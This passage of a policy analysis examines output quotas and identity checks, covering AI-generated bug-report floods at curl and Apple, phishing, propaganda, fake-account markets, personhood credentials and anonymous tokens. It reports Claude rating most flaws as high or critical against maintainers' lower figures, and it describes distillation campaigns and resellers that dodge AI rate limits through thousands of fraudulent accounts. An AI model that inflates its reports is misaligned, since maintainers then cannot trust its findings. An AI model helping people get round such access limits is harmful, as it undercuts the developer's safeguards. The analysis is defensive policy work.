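Uren doubts that the government can do much, because copying is a by-product of a profitable trade in access that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists. In his view, the export controls on Fable probably would have prevented copying, but only because they kept almost everyone else from using the model too. He thinks penalties are more promising for particular companies such as Alibaba, which is listed in New York and does business in the United States.

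Some Chinese companies can also buy access legally. In July, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. American rules blocked direct access to a few of the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 and Fable, but companies based in China could still buy other advanced AI services through Singapore. Alibaba could therefore buy services legally from one American AI company while another accused it of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

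## Which harms fall when volume falls

A volume limit reduces the number of items, but the harm may fall by more than that, by less, or hardly at all, depending on how the harm arises.

Some harm is additive, meaning each item hurts someone regardless of how many others there are. Sexualised images of real people work this way, so halving the number of images roughly halves the harm.

Congestion harm stays low until more items arrive than reviewers can check, and then it climbs. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week and receives 130, so its backlog grows by 30 a week. Cutting submissions by 10%, to 117, slows that growth by 43%, and cutting them by just over 23% stops it. If the team receives 1,000 reports a week, the same 10% cut slows the growth by only 11%. If it receives 90, a cap achieves nothing because the team can already check every report.

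Other harm needs only one success. An intruder who wants to enter a company's network may need just one employee's password. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, all *V* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*V*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*V*

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 100 attempts | 10 attempts |
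|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.6% |

Cutting attempts tenfold makes success almost ten times less likely if it was already unlikely, but has much less effect if it was nearly certain. Keeping the overall chance of success below 5% means allowing about 500 attempts if each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, but only five if each has a 1% chance. A limit that works against a clumsy attacker can therefore fail against a skilled one, or against the same attacker with a better AI model. Attempts also add up over time, so someone limited to 100 a day can make 1,000 in ten days.

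Real attempts are rarely independent. If one filter catches every copy of a message, sending more copies doesn't improve the odds that one gets through. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

### The limits compared

| What was limited | Main harm | Who was counted | Limit | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Kindle titles | Congestion | Publisher's account | 2 per format a week | None published yet |
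| New arXiv papers | Congestion | Submitter | 2 a month | Record 42,152 papers in the first month |
| Highly forwarded WhatsApp messages | Additive | Sender, at each forward | 1 chat at a time | 70% fewer such messages, by WhatsApp's count |
| Text messages in India | Additive | SIM card | 100 a day, later 200 | Complaints still rising in 2017, despite an added minimum price |
| Images from Grok's account on X | Additive | Non-paying users | 0 | Fewer images, but abuse continued |
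| Requests to Claude | Grows as a copier collects answers | Organisation | 4,000 a minute on the lowest tier | 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, by Anthropic's count |

Most of these results are counts of items, and only the Indian complaints come close to measuring harm. A count is a fair substitute for measuring harm when harm is additive and the mix of items stays the same. It can mislead when the harm is congestion, because a 5% fall in submissions might clear one archive's queue and make no visible difference to another's. When a single success is enough to cause the harm, the number of attempts means little without the success rate.

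### When correct reports cause the congestion

Good work can overload reviewers, just as junk can, and some of the best evidence comes from software security. Many companies pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to people who privately report a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The software's maintainers, often volunteers, then have to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and repair the code.

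The curl project, which makes a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying bounties for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's leader, reports that when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, the junk had stopped, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Some 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Ending the payments may have deterred the worst reporters, though AI models were also improving.

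Better reports can mean more work, because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense but has to fix a real flaw. By October curl was receiving about ten reports a day. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice to disregard such reports, since a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. The project can't dismiss minor flaws either. If it refuses to give a genuine flaw a CVE, the standard public identifier for vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue one.

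In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. The project had signed up for the service. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with advice that would have created the flaw it warned about | 1 |

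Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those problems affected security, partly because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed attention. Stenberg also complains that AI reports are far too long, which adds to the reading even when they are right.

The same backlog appears on a larger scale in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a review of the ledger by the security company VulnCheck. At the beginning of November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming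 Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total findings had grown by 11,813 since early September, and the number marked fixed by 15.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its reading is harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 flaws with a released fix because it includes those whose maintainers never replied to the report. The dashboard also shows 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects, so even on that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight.

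Overload is one possible reason, and there is direct evidence for it. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. But many reports were recent, and some maintainers may have decided that a flaw wasn't worth fixing.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic had too few reviewers to keep up, which acted as an unplanned cap on how many reports reached maintainers. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for all of them, which leaves the checking to those projects instead of Anthropic's staff.

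### Quotas for flaw reports

curl now has a quota, but it covers proposed changes to the code, known as pull requests, and not flaw reports. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, announced that each contributor may have only two open at once, whether or not they use AI. He suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their AI agents produce.

Counting open items ties the limit to the reviewers' speed, so nobody has to work out the right monthly number in advance. With a limit of two open changes, a contributor can submit about two a week if the maintainers deal with each change in a week, and about two a month if they need a month.

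In June 2026, Apple limited how many security bug reports each researcher can have open, without disclosing the number. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, the company also introduced a 30-day cooling-off period, but said researchers could easily request a higher limit.

Apple's cap on open bug-bounty reports soon blocked a valid one. *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, used ChatGPT to identify more than 50 potential problems in macOS within three weeks. One could expose protected data on Macs that used an old form of password login for screen sharing, but Bynario had reached its limit and couldn't report it. Apple later contacted the company and investigated the flaw.

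Delaying a report of a software flaw can hurt everyone who uses the software, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime, whereas delaying a research paper mostly hurts its author. The risk grows with the number of reports delayed. If each of 50 delayed reports had a 1% chance of describing a serious flaw, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

Researchers could reduce that risk by sending their most serious findings first, as authors do with their best papers. AI severity ratings may not help them much with this, because they can place nearly everything near the top. KIberblick relays an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put the figure at 51.3%.

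Other organisations have chosen different measures:

- Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that it directs researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to the code.
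- GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses researchers' track records to decide their initial access to its bounty, according to Ticong.
- Apple can pause a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated AI submissions that nobody has validated, and can remove the researcher after more than two pauses.

Track records and penalties burden people who have sent bad reports, while a flat quota also restricts the best researchers. But using track records puts beginners at a disadvantage because they have none.

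curl also tried closing the door completely. It refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced. Reports were still slow in late August, but by mid-September twenty confirmed flaws were waiting for publication. The pause gave the maintainers a rest without removing any flaws from the code.

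Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share that work. The project is trying to raise its capacity to handle reports instead of lowering their volume. The drawback is that attackers can read about the flaws slightly earlier.

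Senders can also limit themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting are exempt. This exemption addresses the main danger of a quota, but only when someone knows the flaw is being exploited.

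### Music streaming without an upload cap

Music services have mostly continued to accept AI-generated uploads but withheld the rewards. Deezer, a French streaming service, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of new uploads. These tracks accounted for only around 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of their plays to be fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. If the true share was 70%, genuine plays of AI tracks made up about 0.15% of all plays. In January 2026 Deezer reported 60,000 AI-generated uploads a day.

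Deezer labels the AI-generated tracks it detects, leaves them out of its recommendations and refuses to pay for fraudulent plays, but listeners can still find the tracks by searching. An unheard track takes up storage but almost no attention, so this approach can relieve congestion without refusing any musician's uploads. Unlike a cap, it depends on being able to detect both AI music and bots.

Spotify's payment rule depends only on play counts. Since 2024, a track has had to reach 1,000 plays within twelve months to earn recording royalties, so someone who uploads 10,000 songs that each get 50 plays earns nothing from them. Spotify also removes spam tracks, and said in September 2025 that it had taken down more than 75 million in a year.

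Spotify's threshold does less against bots. In a 2024 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that a musician had used hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to spread out automated plays, so that no single song attracted suspicion. The indictment quotes the musician's own calculation that the bots could generate 661,440 plays a day. If all of those plays were on Spotify, they could lift about 241,000 tracks over the threshold in a year. With a cap of 100 uploads, the bots would have had to play each song more than 6,600 times a day to reach the same total, which is much easier to notice. So an upload cap could still help catch fraud, even though the uploads themselves do little harm.

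### Phishing

Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. Generative AI can increase the number of these messages or make each one more convincing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the second possibility on 101 people. Of those who received generic emails, 12% clicked a link. The share was 54% for emails that AI had researched and personalised, the same as for emails written by human experts.

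Suppose one click in ten gives away a password, and the attacker needs only one password to enter a company's network. Twenty personalised emails would have a 67% chance of success, compared with 21% for twenty generic ones. The attacker would need about 92 generic emails to match the personalised ones. A quota that cut the attacker's mail by 78% would therefore only cancel out the gain from personalisation.

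The experiment varied the emails but not their number, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of volume. Volume probably matters more when a fraudster steals from individuals one by one. Each victim then adds to the harm, and halving the number of emails should roughly halve the thefts, as long as the fraudster doesn't write better emails.

### Political influence campaigns

A campaign can publish a great deal without reaching many new people. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election, using survey answers and feed data from about 1,500 Americans. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A survey of that size could miss small effects, but where the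 same few people see most of the posts, cutting the number of posts would mainly reduce repeated exposure for those people.

AI makes propaganda campaigns cheaper to run. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined a website with ties to Russian propaganda that began using AI to rewrite news stories in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study doesn't show that the extra articles changed more minds. OpenAI reported in 2024 that none of five covert campaigns it had disrupted seemed to have gained much of an audience by using its models.

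Harm from chatbot conversations may depend more directly on volume. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, which tended to be less accurate.

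Each conversation reaches one person, so the effects of many conversations are closer to additive than those of posts the same people see repeatedly. A quota on conversations could limit how many people a campaign persuades, but it wouldn't make any one conversation less persuasive. The campaign would also have to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas the researchers recruited their participants.

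## How limits are evaded and what identity checks cost

A quota on conversations, books or papers works only if the platform can tell one person from another. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible online unless a trusted authority vouches for each person's identity. Computer scientists still call using multiple accounts to evade limits a Sybil attack.

Douceur considers a site that knows newcomers only by the messages they send. The site can test them itself or ask existing members to vouch for them.

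The test has to be something one participant can't do for two, such as a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. Even then, someone whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one the site accepts can pass as 50 people. The site also has to test everybody at the same moment, which no large website could do. Otherwise, one computer could take the test for any number of invented people, one after another.

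Vouching has a similar weakness. If every newcomer needs *q* vouchers, then *q* dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. Under arXiv's endorsement rule, a single careless endorser could let in many people unless arXiv watches for it. Honest members can also make mistakes. If there are 1,000 of them and each newcomer needs ten vouchers, one person could give a different name to each group of ten and get 100 accepted identities.

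According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, but Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority gives each person just one identity.

Many websites rely on an outside authority to keep identifiers scarce, without having chosen one. A site that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies to keep numbers scarce, but some companies now sell them to businesses by the thousand. Douceur warned that engineers could likewise end the scarcity of internet addresses through a change made for unrelated reasons.

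### What each extra item costs

Platforms can tolerate some evasion if it is expensive enough. Suppose an extra account costs *a*, allows *k* items per period and lasts *T* periods before the platform closes it. The account yields *kT* items, so evasion adds

*a* / (*kT*)

to the cost of each one. A $1 account that allows ten items a week and lasts four weeks adds 2.5 cents an item.

| Change | Account price | Items a week | Weeks before closure | Added cost per item |
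|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 cents |
| Lower limit | $1 | 5 | 4 | 5 cents |
| Faster closure | $1 | 10 | 2 | 5 cents |
| Dearer account | $2 | 10 | 4 | 5 cents |
| Much dearer identity | $100 | 10 | 4 | $2.50 |

Halving the limit, closing an evader's accounts in half the time and doubling the price of an account all have the same effect on the evader. As with API access, closing accounts faster burdens honest users less than lowering the limit does, because it hurts only those the platform bans by mistake.

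An identity check also burdens honest people less than a sign-up fee does. A $100 fee comes to $2.50 a book for an evader who publishes 40 books on an account, but $100 for an author who only ever publishes one. An identity check can cost the evader just as much, because they have to buy or rent someone else's identity, while the author already has one.

### The market for fake accounts

Many platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is signing up. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices, with data from July 2024. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index's researchers identified 17 vendors, selected the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at any one time to calculate prices for more than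 500 platforms in every country. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the Science article that presents the index, notes that nobody had studied this market systematically before.

The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column applies the formula to an account limited to ten posts a day that the platform closes after a week.

| Country where the seller verifies the account | Average price | Added cost per post |
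|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 7.0 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 4.6 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.37 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.14 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.11 cents |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. But those rules do little to protect a platform that accepts phone numbers from anywhere, because an evader can choose the cheapest country. Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, which reveals the country, so anyone posing as a local has to pay the local price.

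That may help explain why accounts on these two apps are expensive, averaging $1.02 worldwide for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram. Verification costs $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon. In the month before 61 national elections, average prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for platforms like Facebook.

These prices cover only the phone check, and an account may need further checks or fail soon afterwards. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer also pays for failures, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per verified account at the lower rate and 29 cents at the higher one. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms recognise many virtual numbers, but a number on a physical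 SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

Even so, verifying accounts in bulk costs little. The university mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Verifying all of them at the average price would have cost $114.

Whether a price deters someone depends on what they earn per item. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index website puts the typical price of a verification at around 50 cents. At the commission estimated for the Storm network, an account limited to 500 emails a day would have earned its spammer about a fifth of a cent daily, so recovering the 50 cents would have taken more than eight months. A fraudster who makes five cents a message would recover it after ten messages.

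Governments can raise prices by restricting the supply of phone numbers. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The Cambridge researchers say the index can track the law's effects once it is in force. A Russian law against registering accounts for other people led vendors to suspend verifications from Russia by September 2025, but vendors in Russia could still sell numbers from other countries.

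### Borrowed names, resold access and other services

Some people evade limits by using accounts in other people's names. Co-authors can take turns submitting papers to arXiv, and a publisher can put books on a relative's account. Checking documents more carefully doesn't help, because each account belongs to a real person with their own quota. How much someone can submit this way depends on how many friends will help or how many strangers they can pay.

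Resellers offer a similar service for AI models, passing customers' requests through many accounts they control, as happened in the distillation campaigns against Claude. The AI company sees only the reseller's accounts. If it closes one, the reseller can move the customers to another, so the customer responsible for the misuse doesn't lose access.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers' costs had fallen because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quotation doesn't show how much of the rise came from resellers, and API limits can't affect someone running an open-weight model. The NCSC also said the attacks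 were noisy and easy to detect, but warned that this might change. If AI companies can recognise the same activity in their own traffic, they can close resellers' accounts sooner.

People can evade a cap without using a false name by splitting their work between platforms. Someone who may post two items a week on each of five sites can post ten a week in total. To stop this, the sites would have to keep a shared count for each person, which would mean exchanging records about their users. People can also move to a service with no limit.

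### Documents, payments and track records

Document checks make extra identities more expensive, but they collect far more information than a website needs to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. The website ends up holding names, faces and passport numbers, which thieves may steal. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI can increasingly produce images and video that pass these checks, and that people sell photographs of themselves holding their passports. Verified accounts are also for sale. DomainTools, in *SecuritySnack*, found a wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that had already met China's real-name requirement.

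Payment records are less intrusive, but virtual cards let one person present many card numbers. A one-off price adds less to each item the longer an account survives, while a subscription of *f* per period adds *f*/*k* to each of the *k* items made in that period. At $5 a month and 40 items a month, that is 12.5 cents an item. Adler and colleagues object that subscriptions burden people with low incomes most and don't stop the most profitable abuse.

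Platforms can also give new accounts a small allowance and raise it as each account builds a good record. Suppose the allowance is one item in the first week, two in the second and so on up to ten. An account that the platform closes after four weeks has then produced ten items, compared with 40 at the full allowance, so a $1 account adds 10 cents to the cost of each item instead of 2.5. An honest newcomer has to wait until the tenth week for the full allowance. The University of Cambridge notes that small vendors already create accounts by hand and "farm" them, so evaders can buy accounts with a track record. AI probably makes it cheaper to keep such accounts looking ordinary while they age.

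### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let someone prove to a website that they are a real person, and not one it has already counted, without revealing who they are. In the design that Adler and colleagues describe, it works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, using evidence that depends on the physical world. That could be a visit in person or a passport.
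2. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential, then places one on their phone or other device.
3. When a website asks for proof, the device presents a pseudonym that belongs to that website alone.
4. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym without revealing the credential.
5. The website checks the proof and counts the person's accounts or items under the pseudonym.

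The credential's holder has a different pseudonym on every site, so websites can't use the credential to combine their records, even with the issuer's help. The issuer doesn't learn where anyone uses it. But a single site can recognise a second sign-up with the same credential, so someone it has banned can't use that credential to return under a new name.

The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear at an office in person or break modern cryptography. It could also let people vouch for AI agents that act for them, so that a site could apply one quota to all of one person's agents.

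Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online. Each issuer gives one credential per person, so a person can hold one from each. With five issuers, a limit of two books a week could become ten. This weakens the cap but still sets a maximum, which a ten-cent phone check does not. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US consultation on internet regulation. With five issuers and one comment per credential, it would have taken at least 3.6 million people to send that many.

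The paper is a proposal and doesn't choose a design, but parts of such a system exist. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential and the EU's digital identity wallets, and suggest building on digital driving licences. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security lists funding for six privacy-preserving wallets and verifiers. A digital wallet alone doesn't enforce a quota, since it may prove someone's age or address without showing whether they have used the site before.

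### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens (or "passes", a clearer term because they aren't units of text) solve a narrower problem. They let a website enforce a limit on people who have accounts elsewhere without learning which account a request came from.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the basic system, called Privacy Pass, with the example of AI agents visiting websites. A user logs in to an AI platform, which allows each user, say, 100 passes an hour. For each pass, the user's device generates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number and returns it. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The device later sends the number and signature to a website, which accepts the request if the signature is valid and nobody has used that number before.

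The disguise, known as a blind signature, is ordinary arithmetic with remainders. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. They are chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, keeping only remainders after division by *N*. To get a signature on *m*, the device picks a random *r* and sends *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives

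(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*

and the device divides by *r* to obtain the signature, *m*^*d*.

With toy values of *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, suppose the device's number is 5 and its random *r* is 2. The device multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the device halves that to get 14. The website can check the pass because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the website sees 5 and 14. Without knowing *r*, they can't match the two, even if they share their records. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long.

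Timing can still reveal who people are, as *Scrappy* (2023) points out. If somebody obtains a pass at 10:04 and a website receives one at 10:05, the two events are probably connected. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) suggests that devices collect passes at random times and store them. It also describes splitting the work between two organisations, so that one checks the device without learning what the pass is for and the other issues the pass without learning whose device it is.

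A website can't cancel a pass after the issuer has signed it, so a user who starts an attack can continue until the passes run out. Newer schemes try to fix this and to avoid needing a separate signature for every request.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a device create up to a fixed number of passes from one credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) store a hidden balance of credits in the credential. The device proves that the balance is large enough without revealing it, and the website deducts credits for the request and returns a new credential with the remainder. A website can deduct more for suspicious requests, or cut off a user by not returning a credential. The user has to wait for each new credential before making another request, which prevents anyone from using the same balance for two requests at once.

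| Scheme | Server time for 1,000 requests | Can a website cut off a user? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use passes, RSA signatures | 2.7 seconds | No | Standard, and the most widely used version |
| Single-use passes, faster method | 0.16 seconds | No | Standard, but only holders of the issuer's secret key can check them |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | No | Standards group stopped work in July 2026 |
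| ACT | 1.8 seconds | Yes | Individual drafts |

The times combine Cloudflare's measurements for issuing and checking. Even the slowest scheme takes less than three milliseconds per request, so computing time is unlikely to decide whether websites adopt these schemes.

### From Apple's devices to the wider web

Apple has issued passes to its users since 2022. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) credits Apple's system with showing that rate limits are an effective tool for websites, but criticises its reliance on device attestation, a check that the user's device is an approved one. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced PACT, a plan with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify to develop anonymous credentials for the web.

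ARC reached a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes how it would work, but the group abandoned ARC on 22 July because it couldn't find an attractive version that would stay private against quantum computers. Someone could record today's requests and use a quantum computer years later to work out which came from the same person. In *Late binding with PQ privacy*, Patton (2026) thinks such computers may arrive as early as 2029. They would let attackers forge the existing RSA passes but not trace old ones, because the random *r* hides the number no matter how much computing power an attacker has.

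ACT is less advanced as a standard. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies its cryptography, and *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) explains how to use it with Privacy Pass. Both drafts date from February, when neither had a working group's backing. According to Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT for limiting AI agents, and the Chrome and Firefox teams were considering uses on the web.

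The cryptography enforces whatever limit the platform applies when it hands out passes, but none of these schemes makes identities scarce. If an AI platform gives every account 100 passes an hour and accounts cost ten cents, an evader can get another 100 passes an hour by spending ten cents on a new account.

Anonymity also makes evaders harder to catch. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and a website that receives anonymous passes has much less information to compare. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on identifying automated visitors, acknowledges that anonymous authentication rules out lists of blocked users and audits of a bot's behaviour. A website loses little if each person really has only one quota, but if fake accounts are cheap, it loses its best evidence that a thousand quotas belong to one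 person.

### People who can't pass the check

Identity checks can exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no passport or recent phone, and others would be in danger if a government learned what they wrote. Adler and colleagues also worry about older people who find the technology difficult and people whose citizenship or residence changes. If 2% of a platform's 100,000 honest users can't pass a check, 2,000 people are shut out, which may well exceed the number of evaders.

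Device checks create another kind of exclusion. Mozilla says of an earlier plan that building a new browser would have become virtually impossible if websites had accepted only approved ones. *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026), a blog post, predicts that passes will begin as a convenience and gradually become compulsory as more sites adopt them. Users of Tor, which hides people's locations, could lose access, as could researchers and archives that collect web pages automatically. The post also predicts that people will farm passes for sale, and warns that the remedy will be stricter hardware checks.

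Platforms can avoid much of this exclusion by giving unverified people a smaller quota instead of none. Under the formula, if a platform closes bad accounts after four weeks and wants evasion to add at least 2.5 cents to the cost of each item, it can allow one item a week to an account that costs ten cents and ten to one that costs $1. An identity that costs $100 could be allowed 1,000 a week with the same deterrence, although the platform's reviewers would probably need a lower cap. People without documents could still publish a book or ask a question, and only heavy users would have to prove who they are.

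Adler and colleagues want issuers of personhood credentials to keep as little information as possible, because a government might force companies to hand over their records. But an issuer that keeps almost nothing will find it harder to replace a lost credential or cancel a stolen one. The credentials also don't stop websites from tracking people in other ways, such as by recognising their browsers.

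### Stolen and rented identities

When a platform makes identities scarce, they become worth stealing. A thief who takes over an established account gets its track record and quota, and the platform may ban the owner for what the thief does. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials expire or that holders periodically verify themselves again. This shortens the useful life of a stolen credential but creates more work for legitimate holders.

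Renting is harder to stop because the owner cooperates. An evader would pay no more for an identity than they can earn with it. If each item brings in 50 cents, an identity that allows ten items a week for four weeks is worth up to $20, and one that allows two a week is worth up to $4. A strict cap therefore reduces the demand for other people's identities. Adler and colleagues similarly expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, if one credential can open any number of accounts on a site.

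The threat of a ban deters some owners from renting out their credentials. A novelist would be foolish to rent out a credential that Amazon might permanently bar from publishing, but someone who never plans to publish a book has little to lose. Such people may accept a few dollars, especially where wages are low, so even an unforgeable credential could be cheap to rent.

Lasting bans also make a platform's mistakes more serious. Suppose a site with a million honest users wrongly bans one in a thousand each year. With ordinary accounts, most of those 1,000 people can open another. If each person has only one credential that the site accepts, they stay locked out unless staff review their appeals, which takes up time the limit was supposed to save.

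## Output limits as a tool for governing frontier AI

Identity checks help an AI company count what one person requests, but someone still has to set the limit. Neither EU law nor US federal law caps the output of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time. A developer may sell as much output as customers will pay for and run as many copies of its own models as its hardware allows.

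### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but it doesn't account for how much the model writes after training.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour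 and staging access to it. Staging access means letting in a few users before the rest, which developers can do without limiting how much each user generates.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. It could conceivably ask for an output limit as a safeguard in a particular case, but the rules don't specify a numerical limit.

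The United States has less law on frontier AI. In September 2026, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass mandatory national requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not cap output.

The most detailed American guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft. For chemistry and biology, it suggests that stricter checks should apply to more dangerous abilities:

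| What the model can do | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|
| Things with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| Things with significant legitimate uses and potential for serious harm | Proof of an institutional affiliation as well, and closer monitoring |
| Things with hardly any legitimate use | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

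The draft's example safeguards also include limits on users whom a developer has caught misusing a model, but no cap on how much other users may generate.

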